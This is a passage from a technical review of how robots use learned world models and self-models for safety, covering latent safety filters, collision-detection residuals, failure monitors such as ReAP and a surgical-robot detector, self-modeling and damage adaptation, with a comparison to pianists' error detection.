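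A filter that checks one action from an ordinary policy avoids much of this problem, but calculating the safety value still involves some selection. The calculation uses the best predicted next state, so a single action that the model wrongly predicts is safe can make a doomed state look recoverable. An equally large error in the cautious direction often makes no difference, because another action still looks safe.

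Wan and colleagues conclude that average accuracy is the wrong standard for a check that determines whether a robot may act. If a search can reach even one region of wrongly approved actions, the check may be unusable. The accuracy figures they collected all came from candidate actions that were not selected to fool the check. Calibration has the same weakness. An alarm threshold set on held-out data keeps its guaranteed error rate only if later cases resemble that data, and choosing actions by their scores changes which cases occur.

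### Low error, wrong choice

Engineers usually train and compare world models by their average prediction error, which can hide the errors that matter for choosing an action. Suppose a gentle lift would lose no sweets and a yank would lose four. Model A predicts losses of 5 and 9, and model B predicts 2.1 and 1.9. Model B has a much smaller mean squared error (4.4, compared with 25), but it wrongly predicts that the yank would lose fewer sweets than the gentle lift. With a safety limit of three sweets, a robot using model B would allow both actions. A robot using model A would reject both, which is too cautious to be useful, although model A ranks the two actions correctly.

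The mean squared error is exactly the sum of two parts, the error in the average outcome across all actions and the error in how each action's outcome differs from that average. Model A has only the first kind of error, and model B has only the second.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both parts in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. They ran 300 different action sequences from the same starting state in a simulator and compared the results with each model's predictions. They did this for four types of world model on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task. The error in the average outcome was the larger part in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

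The researchers then used the true outcomes to correct either the average or the differences between actions. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting only the differences produced better rankings and a better top 30, even though it left more total error than correcting the average. Results for the other eight were unclear on at least one measure. In a separate test of another model, correcting the average worked better on two tasks, so neither correction is always better. A safety filter needs both parts to be right because it compares a prediction with a fixed threshold as well as with other predictions.

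LeWorldModel also ranks actions less accurately when it scores predicted outcomes instead of real ones. On a task with a two-jointed arm, its ranking had a correlation of 0.46 with the true physical ranking when it scored predicted outcomes and 0.98 when it scored real ones. On a block-pushing task, the figures were 0.19 and 0.63. Across the four tasks, its top 30 actions based on predictions and its top 30 based on real outcomes had only about three or four actions in common, when chance alone would give three. On a cube-moving task, even real outcomes produced a useless ranking, so a perfect predictor would not have helped.

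The most extreme result came from removing the part of training that keeps LeWorldModel's latent states distinct. The model's prediction error fell about ten-thousandfold, but its success rate fell on every task. If a model represents every scene in almost the same way, the next representation is easy to predict but gives the robot no useful information.

A second study from October 2026 looked for wrong actions that give a model a lower prediction error than the right one. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on experiments on self-tickling, in which a delay between people's movements and the resulting touch made the touch more ticklish. Breaking the link between action and sensation should make the sensation harder to predict. The researchers tested this on two world models, using 10,000 recorded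 steps from each of four simulated tasks. They kept the starting scene and the outcome fixed, changed the action slightly, and measured the prediction error again.

The error often went down, as though the altered action explained the outcome better than the action that had caused it. The researchers ran 1,000 of these altered actions for each model, task and size of change. On average, the results missed the recorded outcome, and larger changes missed by more. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the original action reaches its own outcome exactly and no alternative can do better. More importantly, many of the wrong actions still had a lower error than the original when the change was large.

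Wang and colleagues then added a training penalty for such preferences. Planning success rose in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points, which suggests that those preferences had been causing some of the failures. Min and colleagues made their own training changes and, over 72 training runs, improved some measures of how well a model distinguishes actions, but found no clear gain in planning success.

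Even if a model ranked actions perfectly, that would not show that the robot is safe. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a safety claim often depends on conditions the model does not include, such as how good the visibility must be and how much uncertainty is acceptable. A model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility but be unable to detect whether the current visibility is within the limits that engineers tested.

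### What could reveal the error

Supporters of lookahead can reply that the errors are still detectable, but only with some signal beyond the prediction itself. In the three-state example, the next camera image would show sweets on the table where the model had predicted a full bag. That image comes too late to prevent this failure, but it could stop the robot from trusting the same prediction again. The Metaworld results support this reply, since the cost that was so misleading on predictions was reliable on real outcomes.

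Other signals might warn of an error before the robot moves. If engineers train several models and only one predicts that a yanked bag recovers, the disagreement is a warning. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) builds a measure of uncertainty into the safety value. But models trained on the same recordings may all learn the same false transition, in which case they will agree and there will be no disagreement to warn of the error.

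Fresh observations do not fully solve the problem either. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, a planner that received only the first image and then relied on its own predictions succeeded in 23% of episodes. Observing the real scene after every step raised its success rate only to 30%. The new images corrected its estimate of where things were, but did not make it better at choosing short plans that would lead to a distant goal.

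Settling the disagreement therefore requires measuring how often robot world models predict success for actions that fail, and whether uncertainty rises for those same actions or only for scenes that look unusual. It also requires testing whether the latent state contains the hazard or needs a separate safety encoder, and whether a mismatch appears while the robot can still stop. People who are unaware of their own paralysis offer a human test of whether a faulty self-model can go uncorrected even when the evidence is available. If wrong approvals usually come with some warning sign, engineers can add that sign to the filter. If they look the same as correct approvals on every signal the robot has, protection will have to come from different sensors or from physical limits on what the robot can do.

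## The case for comparing each prediction with what happened

Even if a wrong approval looks just like a right one before the robot moves, the difference may show up afterwards. On the third view, a prediction should be trusted only if it matches what happens, so the robot should act in small steps, compare each prediction with what its sensors then measure, and stop when the two diverge. This check can work even when the model is wrong or shares the policy's blind spots, because the sensors measure what actually happened. Many robot arms already do this with a model much simpler than a learned world model.

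### How a robot arm detects a collision

To move in a particular way, a robot arm needs a particular torque, or turning force, at each joint. Engineers can calculate it from the arm's masses and lengths, gravity and friction. If the motors are not supplying the torque that the measured movement requires, something else must be pushing on the arm:

external torque = torque required for the measured movement − motor torque

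*Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) reviews methods based on this comparison. Commercial arms from KUKA, Franka Emika and ABB use such methods. The paper also explains that no planner can guarantee that a robot and a person will never collide, because people generally move about ten times faster than a typical geared robot.

The calculation needs the arm's acceleration, which the usual joint sensors do not measure. A common way around this is to predict the arm's momentum from the motor torque, gravity and friction, and multiply the gap between the actual and predicted momentum by a gain, K. The result is the residual, r, which follows the external torque with a short lag:

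dr/dt = K · (external torque − r)

In *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025), for example, the robot declares a collision when the size of the residual exceeds a fixed threshold. If a steady external torque τ begins at time zero and the threshold is ε, the time to detection is

t = (1/K) · ln(τ / (τ − ε))

With a gain of 50 per second and a threshold of 2 newton-metres, a contact that adds 10 newton-metres sets off the alarm after 4.5 milliseconds, and one that adds 2.5 does so after 32. A contact that adds 1.5 never sets it off. A lower threshold would catch it, but errors in the friction model also end up in the residual, so the robot would sometimes stop when nothing had touched it. A higher gain shortens the delay but amplifies sensor noise.

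*Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (Mohammad, Piosik and colleagues, 2025) eased this trade-off by adding a cheap motion sensor to the robot. The sensor let the researchers estimate acceleration well enough to calculate the external force directly. Their robot detected collisions and trapped objects within 3 to 39 milliseconds, in as little as half the time the momentum method took.

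Errors in this kind of model are much easier to find than errors in a latent safety filter. Engineers can move the arm through empty space, where the residual should stay near zero, and any residual is noise or a fault in the model. They lose some of this protection if the robot also uses its model to decide how serious a contact is. According to *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), industrial robots commonly stop at every collision they detect. The paper tests robots that instead estimate the force of the collision and keep working if it is low enough. This raises productivity, but a robot can keep working when it should have stopped if its model underestimates the force.

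### Comparing imagined futures with real ones

A learned world model predicts a whole scene, so its errors have no physical unit such as newton-metres. In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) examined whether comparing predictions with outcomes is still informative in two world-action models. Cosmos-Policy, which they ran on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, generates its actions and its forecast together. LingBot-VA, which controlled two simulated arms on about 50 tasks, forecasts the future first and then computes the actions that would produce it.

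After the robot had carried out its actions, the researchers encoded the real scene and compared it with the forecast:

consistency = exp(−0.1 · d)

Here d is the mean squared difference between the predicted and real latent states, so a perfect forecast scores 1. Successful attempts generally scored higher than failed ones. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

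Those figures make the method look better than it is, because they include only tasks on which successes were more consistent than failures on average. On some other tasks, such as turning on a tap, failures were more consistent, usually because the robot had got stuck. When nothing in the scene moves, a prediction that nothing will move is accurate. Ruan and colleagues call this background collapse. In both systems, consistency tended to be lower when the scene changed more (correlations of −0.47 and −0.35). A monitor that checks only for prediction errors can therefore miss a robot that fails by doing nothing, which matters if it has left a pan on a hotplate. The scores were also averaged over a whole attempt, so the AUC measures how well they separate successes from failures once the attempts are over, but a useful alarm has to come earlier.

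The researchers then used consistency to choose among eight candidate actions. In a simulator, they could carry out each action from the same starting point and keep the one whose forecast was most accurate. This raised success on the kitchen tasks from 66.6% to 68.0%. A real robot can't try all eight from the same starting point, so the researchers proposed averaging the eight forecasts and choosing the action whose forecast is closest to the average. This method raised success from 66.6% to 67.3% on the kitchen tasks and from 90.2% to 93.0% on the two-armed tasks. The kitchen gain is about 8 runs in 1,200, which could easily be chance. The two-armed gain, about 14 runs in 500, is more suggestive but still uncertain.

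The version for real robots also no longer compares forecasts with what happened. It may be useful for discarding odd forecasts, but like any check that relies only on the model, it can miss an error that all eight forecasts share.

### Learning what a normal run looks like

A monitor doesn't need examples of failure if it can learn what success looks like and flag departures from it. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, built such a monitor for a surgical robot. They tested it on two simulated tasks (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two tasks with a real robot (pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a shunt, a small tube).

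The monitor's world model learned only from successful demonstrations. The model takes four recent camera images and the next four commands, and predicts the range of latent states that might follow by transforming random noise into plausible outcomes. To score a real outcome, the monitor runs the transformation backwards to find the noise that would have produced it. An outcome that corresponds to very unlikely noise is unusual for a successful run.

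The researchers recorded 19 more successful runs of each task and set the alarm threshold at the highest score among them. This is a simple case of conformal calibration. A new successful run under the same conditions is no more likely than any of those 19 to have the highest score of the 20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses, so the researchers had to measure that.

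The researchers did this on 320 failed runs covering 20 kinds of failure and on 80 successful runs. They also tried other scores, including the plain distance between the real outcome and a single prediction, and the spread among 16 sampled predictions.

| Score | Failures detected, wrist camera | False alarms, wrist camera | Failures detected, fixed camera | False alarms, fixed camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
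| How unusual the outcome is | 95.6% | 2.5% | 46.2% | 0% |
| The same, with a model that ignores commands | 83.4% | 3.8% | 46.9% | 2.5% |
| Distance from one prediction | 19.7% | 7.5% | 23.4% | 1.2% |
| Spread among predictions | 4.1% | 0% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

The first and third rows use the same world model and the same images, so the large gap between them comes from the choice of score. Suppose, for example, that in successful runs a needle always swings one centimetre to the left or right, and the model's single prediction lies in the middle. Every normal run then has an error of one centimetre, while a jammed needle that does not swing has an error of zero. A score based on the full range of normal outcomes would flag the jammed needle. With plain prediction error, even the best threshold chosen afterwards, allowing 5% false alarms, would have raised the detection rate only to 29.1%, so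 the choice of threshold does not explain the poor result.

The choice of camera mattered just as much. Most of these failures happen at the tip of the instrument, which the wrist camera shows close up. With the fixed camera, the same method missed more than half of them. The overall detection rate is also slightly higher than it would be in routine use, because the researchers caused 230 of the failures deliberately, for instance by opening the gripper or moving the needle. With the wrist camera, the monitor detected 98.7% of these deliberate failures and 87.8% of the 90 that occurred naturally.

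### Robots that model their own bodies

A mismatch can also help the robot correct its model, much as people adjust their movements after a prediction error. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson showed this in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006) with a four-legged robot that started without a model of how its parts fitted together. The robot moved its joints, recorded how its body tilted, and searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted the same way. When several candidates fitted the data, it tried a movement for which their predictions differed, since the result would rule some out. It then used the best candidate to work out how to walk.

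When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot's movements no longer had the results its model predicted. The robot revised the model to fit the new readings and used it to find a different gait. This is the most ambitious version of the third position, because the robot uses the mismatch both to detect the error and to correct it.

That robot's model covered tilt and little else. Hu, Yu and Tan (2024) write in *Self-Modeling Robots by Photographing* that later researchers have aimed for whole-body models that can serve many tasks. Their own method learns a robot's shape, colouring and movement from ordinary photographs and joint readings, without a depth camera.

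A robot can learn from photographs of itself only if it can be picked out in them. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra, 2025) tested an existing method, designed to pick out the robot by colour against a white background, on a small arm in front of leaves, pigeons and laboratory clutter. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the outline the method found and the true one was only 0.15 to 0.25. A network trained to recognize the robot raised the overlap to between 0.67 and 0.71. Blur and other image noise made errors in the reconstructed body three to five times larger, and filters suited to each type of noise removed most of the increase. If a robot mistakes part of the background for its arm, a mismatch between prediction and image is not evidence of a problem with the arm.

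Even when the images are clean, comparing them may not reveal errors in where a model places the robot's hand. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, compared two models of a simulated seven-jointed arm that were identical except for the positions and directions of the joint axes. One had learned its axes from images and the other from measurements of the hand's position. Their scores on a standard measure of image quality differed by only 0.55 decibels, but the model that learned from images misplaced the hand by an average of 34.19 millimetres, compared with 2.49 millimetres for the other. When the background was changed from white to black, the model that learned from images got the better image score.

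Planning with the two models also failed to show which was more accurate. For each target, the planner found joint angles that put the predicted hand within about 0.03 millimetres of it. When the simulated arm moved to those angles, it missed by an average of 7.6 millimetres with one model and 2.3 with the other. The small predicted error therefore showed only that the planner had solved the model's own equations. Images can be equally uninformative. A smooth cylinder looks almost the same however far it turns about its axis, so a picture cannot show whether the model has that rotation right.

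On a real six-jointed arm, Chen and Tan's self-model predicted the position of the hand with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated version of the standard model. It was not clearly better at reaching. On the 12 targets that both models could reach, the median miss was 6.0 millimetres with the self-model and 4.8 with the standard one. When the robot corrected itself using an external camera that tracked a marker on the hand, the self-model's median miss across its 14 reachable targets fell from 6.2 to 4.3 millimetres.

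### Adapting to damage

Recent work has made adaptation much faster, at least for robots whose designers prepared for damage. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) built a soft robotic wrist from six flexible lattice tubes. A camera inside the wrist measures how it bends, and a network uses this to estimate the forces on the wrist. Cutting a strut or melting two together changes how a tube bends, so the estimate becomes wrong.

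The researchers trained the network on tubes with known damage. They then selected 30 representative damage states, z₁ to z₃₀, for which the network W predicts different forces from the same measured shape p. To adapt to new damage, the wrist collects a short sample of movements and finds the weights a that make the combined prediction fit the measured forces:

force = a₁·W(p, z₁) + a₂·W(p, z₂) + … + a₃₀·W(p, z₃₀)

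Adapting changes only the weights, so the calculation takes seconds. On single tubes with one cut, it reduced the force-sensing error by an average of 87%. Adapting the whole wrist required 60 seconds of data and 4.5 seconds of computing. In a demonstration, an ordinary robot arm used the wrist to follow a curved surface by touch. Before the damage, the wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path. After the researchers burned one tube, cut another and let the system adapt, it again stayed in contact for 85%, averaged over three trials. Without adapting, the damaged wrist soon lost contact and did not regain it.

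The method also worked on tubes that the researchers had cut and then glued, although the network had not been trained on repaired tubes. But the method needs something reliable to compare its predictions with, either a force sensor or an object of known weight. A robot with only its own faulty estimate of the force could not have corrected that estimate.

Gathering data after damage can be dangerous. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (Pokhrel, Datar and colleagues, 2026) points out that driving a damaged vehicle with the wrong model can worsen the damage or send the vehicle off a cliff. The paper's model instead receives a written description of the damage, such as "tire puncture front right", and adjusts its predictions at once. In simulation, this reduced prediction error by up to 81%. For vehicles with a broken axle,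 the error was 0.26, compared with 1.73 for another model retrained on 10 minutes of driving with the damage.

The description has to come from an outside system that has already diagnosed the fault. It may also contribute less than the 81% suggests. In a separate test on vehicles with a broken axle, the error was 0.28 with the correct description and 0.29 with a description of an undamaged vehicle. The model had trained on damaged vehicles, while the methods it was compared with had started from healthy ones. It also receives the last two seconds of the vehicle's motion, which may provide most of the information it needs. If so, the result is partly due to comparing commands with their outcomes.

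### When a mismatch is harmless

Stopping a robot at every mismatch works only if mismatches mean that something has gone wrong. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this first on three world models that take actions into account (LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM). Giving a model the wrong action raised its prediction error, as it should. But changing the colours in the scene also raised the error, even though the simulated objects were in the same places.

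On a block-pushing task, the researchers matched a colour change and a wrong action so that both altered the image by about the same amount. The colour change raised the prediction error 16 times as much as the wrong action did in DINO-WM, and 6 times as much in JEPA-WM. A robot that used this error as its alarm might stop when the lighting changes but carry on after a slip.

Engineers also cannot correct for colour by subtracting a fixed amount from the error, because in another model, V-JEPA2, changing the colours throughout a video slightly lowered the error. Repeating a single frame raised V-JEPA2's error, whereas the error fell when the kitchen robots got stuck.

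The researchers also showed V-JEPA2 simulated videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling.

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

On average, stopping produced the higher error in both settings, so a ball that passed through a solid platform counted as less surprising than one that came to rest on it. Hristov and colleagues then set a single error threshold using separate scenes and applied it to the rest. It flagged about 69% of the possible events as impossible, including every video of a ball resting on a solid platform.

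In this test, V-JEPA2 received videos but no robot actions, so 69% is not an estimate of how often a robot's monitor would raise a false alarm. The result does rule out using raw prediction error as a general measure of physical surprise. The surgical monitor avoids part of the problem because it learns how much successful runs vary and has a separate threshold for each task and camera. But those thresholds are valid only under conditions like those of the 19 calibration runs, and a new lamp in the operating room could invalidate them.

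### When a mismatch comes too late

Even a perfect comparison can only be made after the robot has begun to act. Once the robot has yanked the bag of sweets, an alarm cannot stop the spill. The surgical monitor took an average of 0.98 seconds to raise an alarm after a failure began. It detected a lost grip on tissue in 0.07 seconds and a dropped needle in 0.44 seconds, after the needle had fallen. Collision detectors are much faster, but they also respond only after contact, so they cannot reduce the force of the first impact, which depends on the arm's speed and weight.

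The reply is that the robot should make each step small enough to survive being wrong. The distance an arm travels after something goes wrong is at most

distance = v·(T + t) + v²/(2a)

Here v is the robot's speed, T is the longest wait until the next comparison, t is the time needed to detect the mismatch and react, and a is how sharply the robot can brake. Suppose an arm moves at 25 centimetres per second, needs 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If it checks only after a chunk lasting 0.4 seconds, it can travel 14 centimetres before it stops. Checking every 0.05 seconds reduces this distance to about 5 centimetres, and also slowing the arm to 5 centimetres per second reduces it to less than 1 centimetre. The slower arm also has a twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy if it hits something.

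Many risky actions have a gentler version. A robot can, for example, raise the bag of sweets slowly and lower it again if the contents begin to slide. But small steps take longer, and they produce small mismatches between prediction and outcome, which are harder to tell from noise. When Huang and colleagues shortened the interval over which their model predicted, it detected fewer failures, probably because departures from normal take time to become visible.

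A model's predictions may also be accurate right up to the step that fails. If a robot slowly tilts a cup of coffee, a model that ignores the liquid may predict every image well until the coffee reaches the rim and the next degree of tilt spills it. Small steps limit how much spills, but the earlier accurate predictions were no evidence that the next step was safe.

Some actions cannot be tried first in a small, reversible way. A robot cannot partly release a glass above a hard floor or undo a cut in the wrong tissue, and a vehicle with a punctured tyre may have no safe place to test its steering. Stopping can also do harm. Haddadin and colleagues warn that a robot that freezes after a collision may trap the person it has hit, so it may need to back away to respond safely. In such cases the robot needs a warning before the outcome, so it must rely on lookahead or on a monitor that forecasts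 failure.

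## Can a wrong action be caught before it is finished?

The three views of robot self-models differ first on when to expect a warning: before the robot moves, partway through the action, or, if the self-model's errors stay hidden, perhaps only after the damage is done.

People often seem to know that a movement is going wrong while they are still making it, which makes them a useful test case. For a pianist heading for the wrong key, "catching" the error could mean only detecting it, softening it by pressing more gently, or preventing it by pulling the finger back before the note sounds. A robot's safety check is meant to prevent errors, so evidence that people detect or soften theirs is only indirect evidence that such a check could work.

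### Wrong notes on the piano

In *Nobody Is Perfect*, Maidhof, Rieger and colleagues (2009) recorded the brain activity of ten highly trained pianists with scalp electrodes. The pianists wore blindfolds and played fast patterns from memory with both hands. The researchers looked for moments when one hand pressed a wrong key while the other pressed the right one. They compared an average of 62 such errors per pianist with 682 correct keypresses.

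The electrical signal over the middle of the scalp was more negative before wrong notes than before correct ones. The difference peaked about 100 milliseconds before the keypress, so the sound of the wrong note cannot have caused it. The pianists also pressed wrong keys more slowly, averaging 59 on the 0 to 127 scale that digital pianos use for keypress speed, compared with 64 for correct keys. The other hand, playing a correct note at the same moment, averaged 63, so the reduction was largely confined to the hand making the mistake. But the gap since the previous note grew in both hands, from 367 to about 405 milliseconds.

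Maidhof and colleagues suggest that a forward model predicted the result of the movement and that the brain compared this prediction with the intended note. The pianists still played all of these wrong notes. The researchers found the errors in the piano's record, so they could not have counted a finger that started towards the wrong key and turned back in time. The pianists were also told to keep playing after a mistake. The experiment therefore cannot show how often early detection prevents a wrong note.

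Softening has another possible explanation, which the same researchers raise about an earlier experiment with typists. The command that produces an error may be weaker than the one that produces a correct keypress, so the finger would press softly even without any correction.

Another problem was that wrong notes followed longer gaps than correct ones, so the brain's response to the previous note may have overlapped with them differently. Maidhof, Pitkäniemi and Tervaniemi (2013), in *Predictive error detection in pianists*, dealt with this by comparing wrong notes only with correct notes that followed a gap of about the same length. They analysed another ten pianists, who played with the right hand while cameras tracked their fingers, and still found the negative signal before errors.

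But a very similar signal preceded correct notes that came just before a wrong one. The brain may have already detected the coming error, which would have been roughly 200 milliseconds away at the required tempo. Or perhaps the signal occurs when the pianist is struggling with a passage, whether or not the next key is correct. In that case, it would be closer to a robot's measure of uncertainty than to a prediction of failure, and a pianist who stopped at every such signal would also leave out correct notes.

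A finger touches the surface of a key before pressing it down, and the finger-tracking results tentatively suggest that this touch helps the pianist detect the error. If so, the pianist is partly comparing a prediction with early feedback, as the third view recommends.

*Error monitoring in musicians* (Maidhof, 2013), a review of this research, reports that the signal gives less warning as the tempo rises. With about 360 milliseconds between notes, it appeared 150 to 80 milliseconds before the wrong note, but with 125 milliseconds between notes, it appeared only 70 to 20 milliseconds before. The signal also appeared when the piano was silent. In one experiment, activity in two frontal regions of the brain became more synchronized about 100 milliseconds before errors, and a larger increase was associated with softer wrong notes. This supports the idea that softening is a correction, though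 it is only a correlation.

### How late a person can change a movement

Maidhof cites a pointing experiment in which participants began to correct the path of the hand 30 milliseconds after it started moving. Feedback from the moving hand is very unlikely to have caused a correction that soon. However, the 30 milliseconds are measured from the start of the movement, not from the event that made the correction necessary, so the brain may have been preparing the correction before the hand moved.

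Cancelling a movement is harder. In a stop-signal task, a person presses a button as quickly as possible when a shape appears, but on some trials a tone tells them not to. Psychologists usually describe the outcome as a race between starting the movement and stopping it. The person stops in time if

delay before the tone + stopping time < reaction time

Healthy adults typically take about 200 to 250 milliseconds to stop. Suppose someone would press the button 450 milliseconds after the shape appears and needs 220 milliseconds to stop. A tone 200 milliseconds after the shape comes early enough, because they can stop by 420 milliseconds. A tone at 250 milliseconds comes too late, because they could not stop until 470 milliseconds, even though they have not yet pressed the button when the tone sounds.

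By this measure, a warning 100 milliseconds before a keypress leaves too little time to cancel it. The comparison is rough, since the stopping time includes the time needed to hear the tone, which an internal warning would not require, and the brain signal begins before its peak. But it fits what the pianists did. They pressed the wrong key a little more slowly, as would be expected if a warning came early enough to soften the action but too late to prevent it.

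### Scoring the present scene and the next one

Unlike the pianist, a robot can check a planned action before sending anything to its motors. *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor, also called ReAP, that does this and also checks the present scene.

ReAP's detector gives the current latent state a risk score from 0 to 1. Its predictor, a latent dynamics model, predicts the state that the proposed actions will lead to, and ReAP scores that state with the same network it uses for the current state.

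The monitor raises an alarm if either score reaches its threshold. Liu and colleagues set the two thresholds separately, using successful runs kept out of training. The thresholds can vary during a run, since some stages of a normal task look riskier than others.

To judge the monitor, the researchers used a measure that rewards early alarms. A failed run earns 1 minus the fraction of the run that had passed when the first alarm came, and a missed failure earns nothing. The time-weighted accuracy is

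½ × (average credit for failed runs + share of successful runs with no alarm)

Suppose four runs of 100 steps fail. The monitor raises an alarm at step 20 in the first, step 50 in the second and step 80 in the third, and misses the fourth. The runs earn credits of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.375. If 8 of 10 successful runs finish without an alarm, the time-weighted accuracy is ½ × (0.375 + 0.8), or about 0.59. Ordinary balanced accuracy, which ignores timing, would be ½ × (0.75 + 0.8), or about 0.78.

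A monitor that never raises an alarm has a time-weighted accuracy of 0.5, and so does one that raises an alarm at the start of every run. It is therefore best to judge a monitor by how far its score is above 0.5.

The main test ran OpenVLA, a policy that acts on images and written instructions, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated robot-arm tasks. Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with several other monitors, including FIPER, which combines measures of how unfamiliar the scene looks and how uncertain the policy is about its next action. The table gives the average alarm time as a fraction of the failed run's length, counting a missed failure as 1.

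| Monitor | Time-weighted accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP, detector only | 0.671 | 0.744 | 0.450 |
| ReAP, predictor only | 0.683 | 0.764 | 0.406 |
| ReAP, both | 0.701 | 0.770 | 0.326 |
| FIPER | 0.559 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

FIPER is better at telling failed runs from successful ones, but its alarms come much later. Judging by the numbers of detected failures, ReAP caught about 81% of failures and raised false alarms in about 27% of successful runs, while FIPER caught about 68% with about 7% false alarms. FIPER would be the better choice for sorting recordings afterwards. For stopping a robot, ReAP's earlier alarms may be worth the extra interruptions, depending on how disruptive they are. The comparison also put FIPER at a disadvantage, because OpenVLA normally gives a single fixed answer, so the researchers had to generate artificial variation to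 measure its uncertainty.

Liu and colleagues then ran ReAP live on a real two-armed robot, with 40 test runs for each of three tasks. Its time-weighted accuracy was 0.603 for folding cloth, 0.818 for stacking plates and 0.718 for picking up cubes. It did better than the other monitors on plates and cubes, but SAFE, which reads the policy's internal activity, scored higher on cloth, at 0.624. ReAP was fast enough for live use, with the detector taking about 10 milliseconds and the predictor adding about 14 milliseconds to the policy's usual 67.

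In the live test, the researchers only logged ReAP's alarms and let the robot carry on, so the test measured detection. They gave no separate scores for the detector and the predictor, so we cannot tell whether looking ahead helped on the real robot.

### How much looking ahead adds

In simulation, looking ahead gave a modest gain. With OpenVLA, the predictor scored 0.012 higher than the detector, which is less than the detector's own variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.021). Using the predictor and detector together raised the score by 0.030 over the detector alone. This gain ranged from 0.012 to 0.030 across the four combinations of policy and tasks that Liu and colleagues tried. Because it was positive in all four, it is probably real, but it may not come entirely from looking ahead, since two separate alarms will often detect more failures than one even if neither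 looks ahead.

The predictor also predicted only one step ahead with OpenVLA, because OpenVLA proposes one action at a time. With π0, which proposes longer sequences of actions, the researchers varied the lookahead from 1 to 30 steps. The predictor's score stayed between 0.736 and 0.755 and was highest at 10 steps.

At one threshold setting, the results with OpenVLA are more favourable to the predictor. Of 75 failed runs, both parts of ReAP caught 41, the predictor alone caught another 17, and the detector alone caught 4. With π0, however, the detector alone caught 9 failures and the predictor alone caught 4. The two parts seem to detect different problems. In one case, only the predictor raised an alarm when the gripper turned too far during a grasp. The detector was better at recognizing objects that had already tipped over.

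Liu and colleagues checked whether the predictor used the proposed action. When they replaced it with an action from another run of the same task, the predictor's score fell from 0.683 to 0.618, so the action mattered. But the error in the predicted latent state rose by only about 7%, which suggests that most of the prediction came from the present scene. When they trained a predictor with every action set to zero, the score dropped to 0.520. The detector scored 0.671 without receiving actions either, so something other than the missing information must have hurt this version of the predictor. The drop therefore overstates the value of knowing the action.

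The training labels made a much larger difference than looking ahead. The researchers knew only whether each run had succeeded or failed, and not when a failure began. They gave every image from a successful run a risk of 0. In a failed run, the risk rose steadily with time:

risk label = steps so far / total steps

Suppose a robot drops a mug a fifth of the way through a failed run. The image of the falling mug gets a label of 0.2, while an image near the end, when nothing new is happening, gets 0.9. Images from the start get almost the same label as images from a successful run. Training therefore gives the monitor little direct information about what early signs of failure look like.

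Even so, the rising labels worked better than labeling every image from a failed run 1. With that constant label, the detector's time-weighted accuracy was 0.465, and its average alarm came 95% of the way through the run. Switching to rising labels raised the accuracy by about 0.21, roughly seven times as much as adding the predictor did.

Labels like these could teach a monitor to recognize how long the robot has been working. A related survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested 27 systems that judge robot behaviour and found that their moment-by-moment scores followed the progression of a run more closely than the actual state of the task. In a simulator, elapsed time can help identify failed runs, because successful runs end early while failed ones continue to the time limit. In the LIBERO-10 analysis, failed runs lasted 535 frames.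 If every successful run had finished by frame 450, a timer that raised an alarm at that point would have a time-weighted accuracy of about 0.58, above FIPER's, without examining the scene.

Another weakness of time-weighted accuracy is that it measures the alarm's timing against the length of the run. An alarm a third of the way through gets the same credit whether the mug fell long before or has yet to fall. Liang and colleagues recommend comparing the alarm's timing with that of the decisive event instead. Liu and colleagues made a rough version of this comparison, using a vision-language model to estimate when each failure began. For the failures ReAP detected, its alarms came before that moment by an average of 8.1% of the run with OpenVLA and 4.5% with π0. FIPER's alarms came after it, by 49% and 18% respectively.

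These figures support the claim that ReAP can give advance warning, but a monitor that raises alarms at almost anything can also have an early average. Diff-DAgger, which measures the policy's uncertainty, was even earlier with π0, by 12% of the run, but it also raised an alarm in about 93% of successful runs.

### Reading the world model or the policy

ReAP scores one moment at a time. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, argue that long tasks require a memory of what came before. An object on the table is normal before the robot tries to lift it, but a sign of failure afterwards. Their monitor uses a world model to predict the latent state that each proposed chunk of actions will produce, and a second network processes the whole series of predictions so far.

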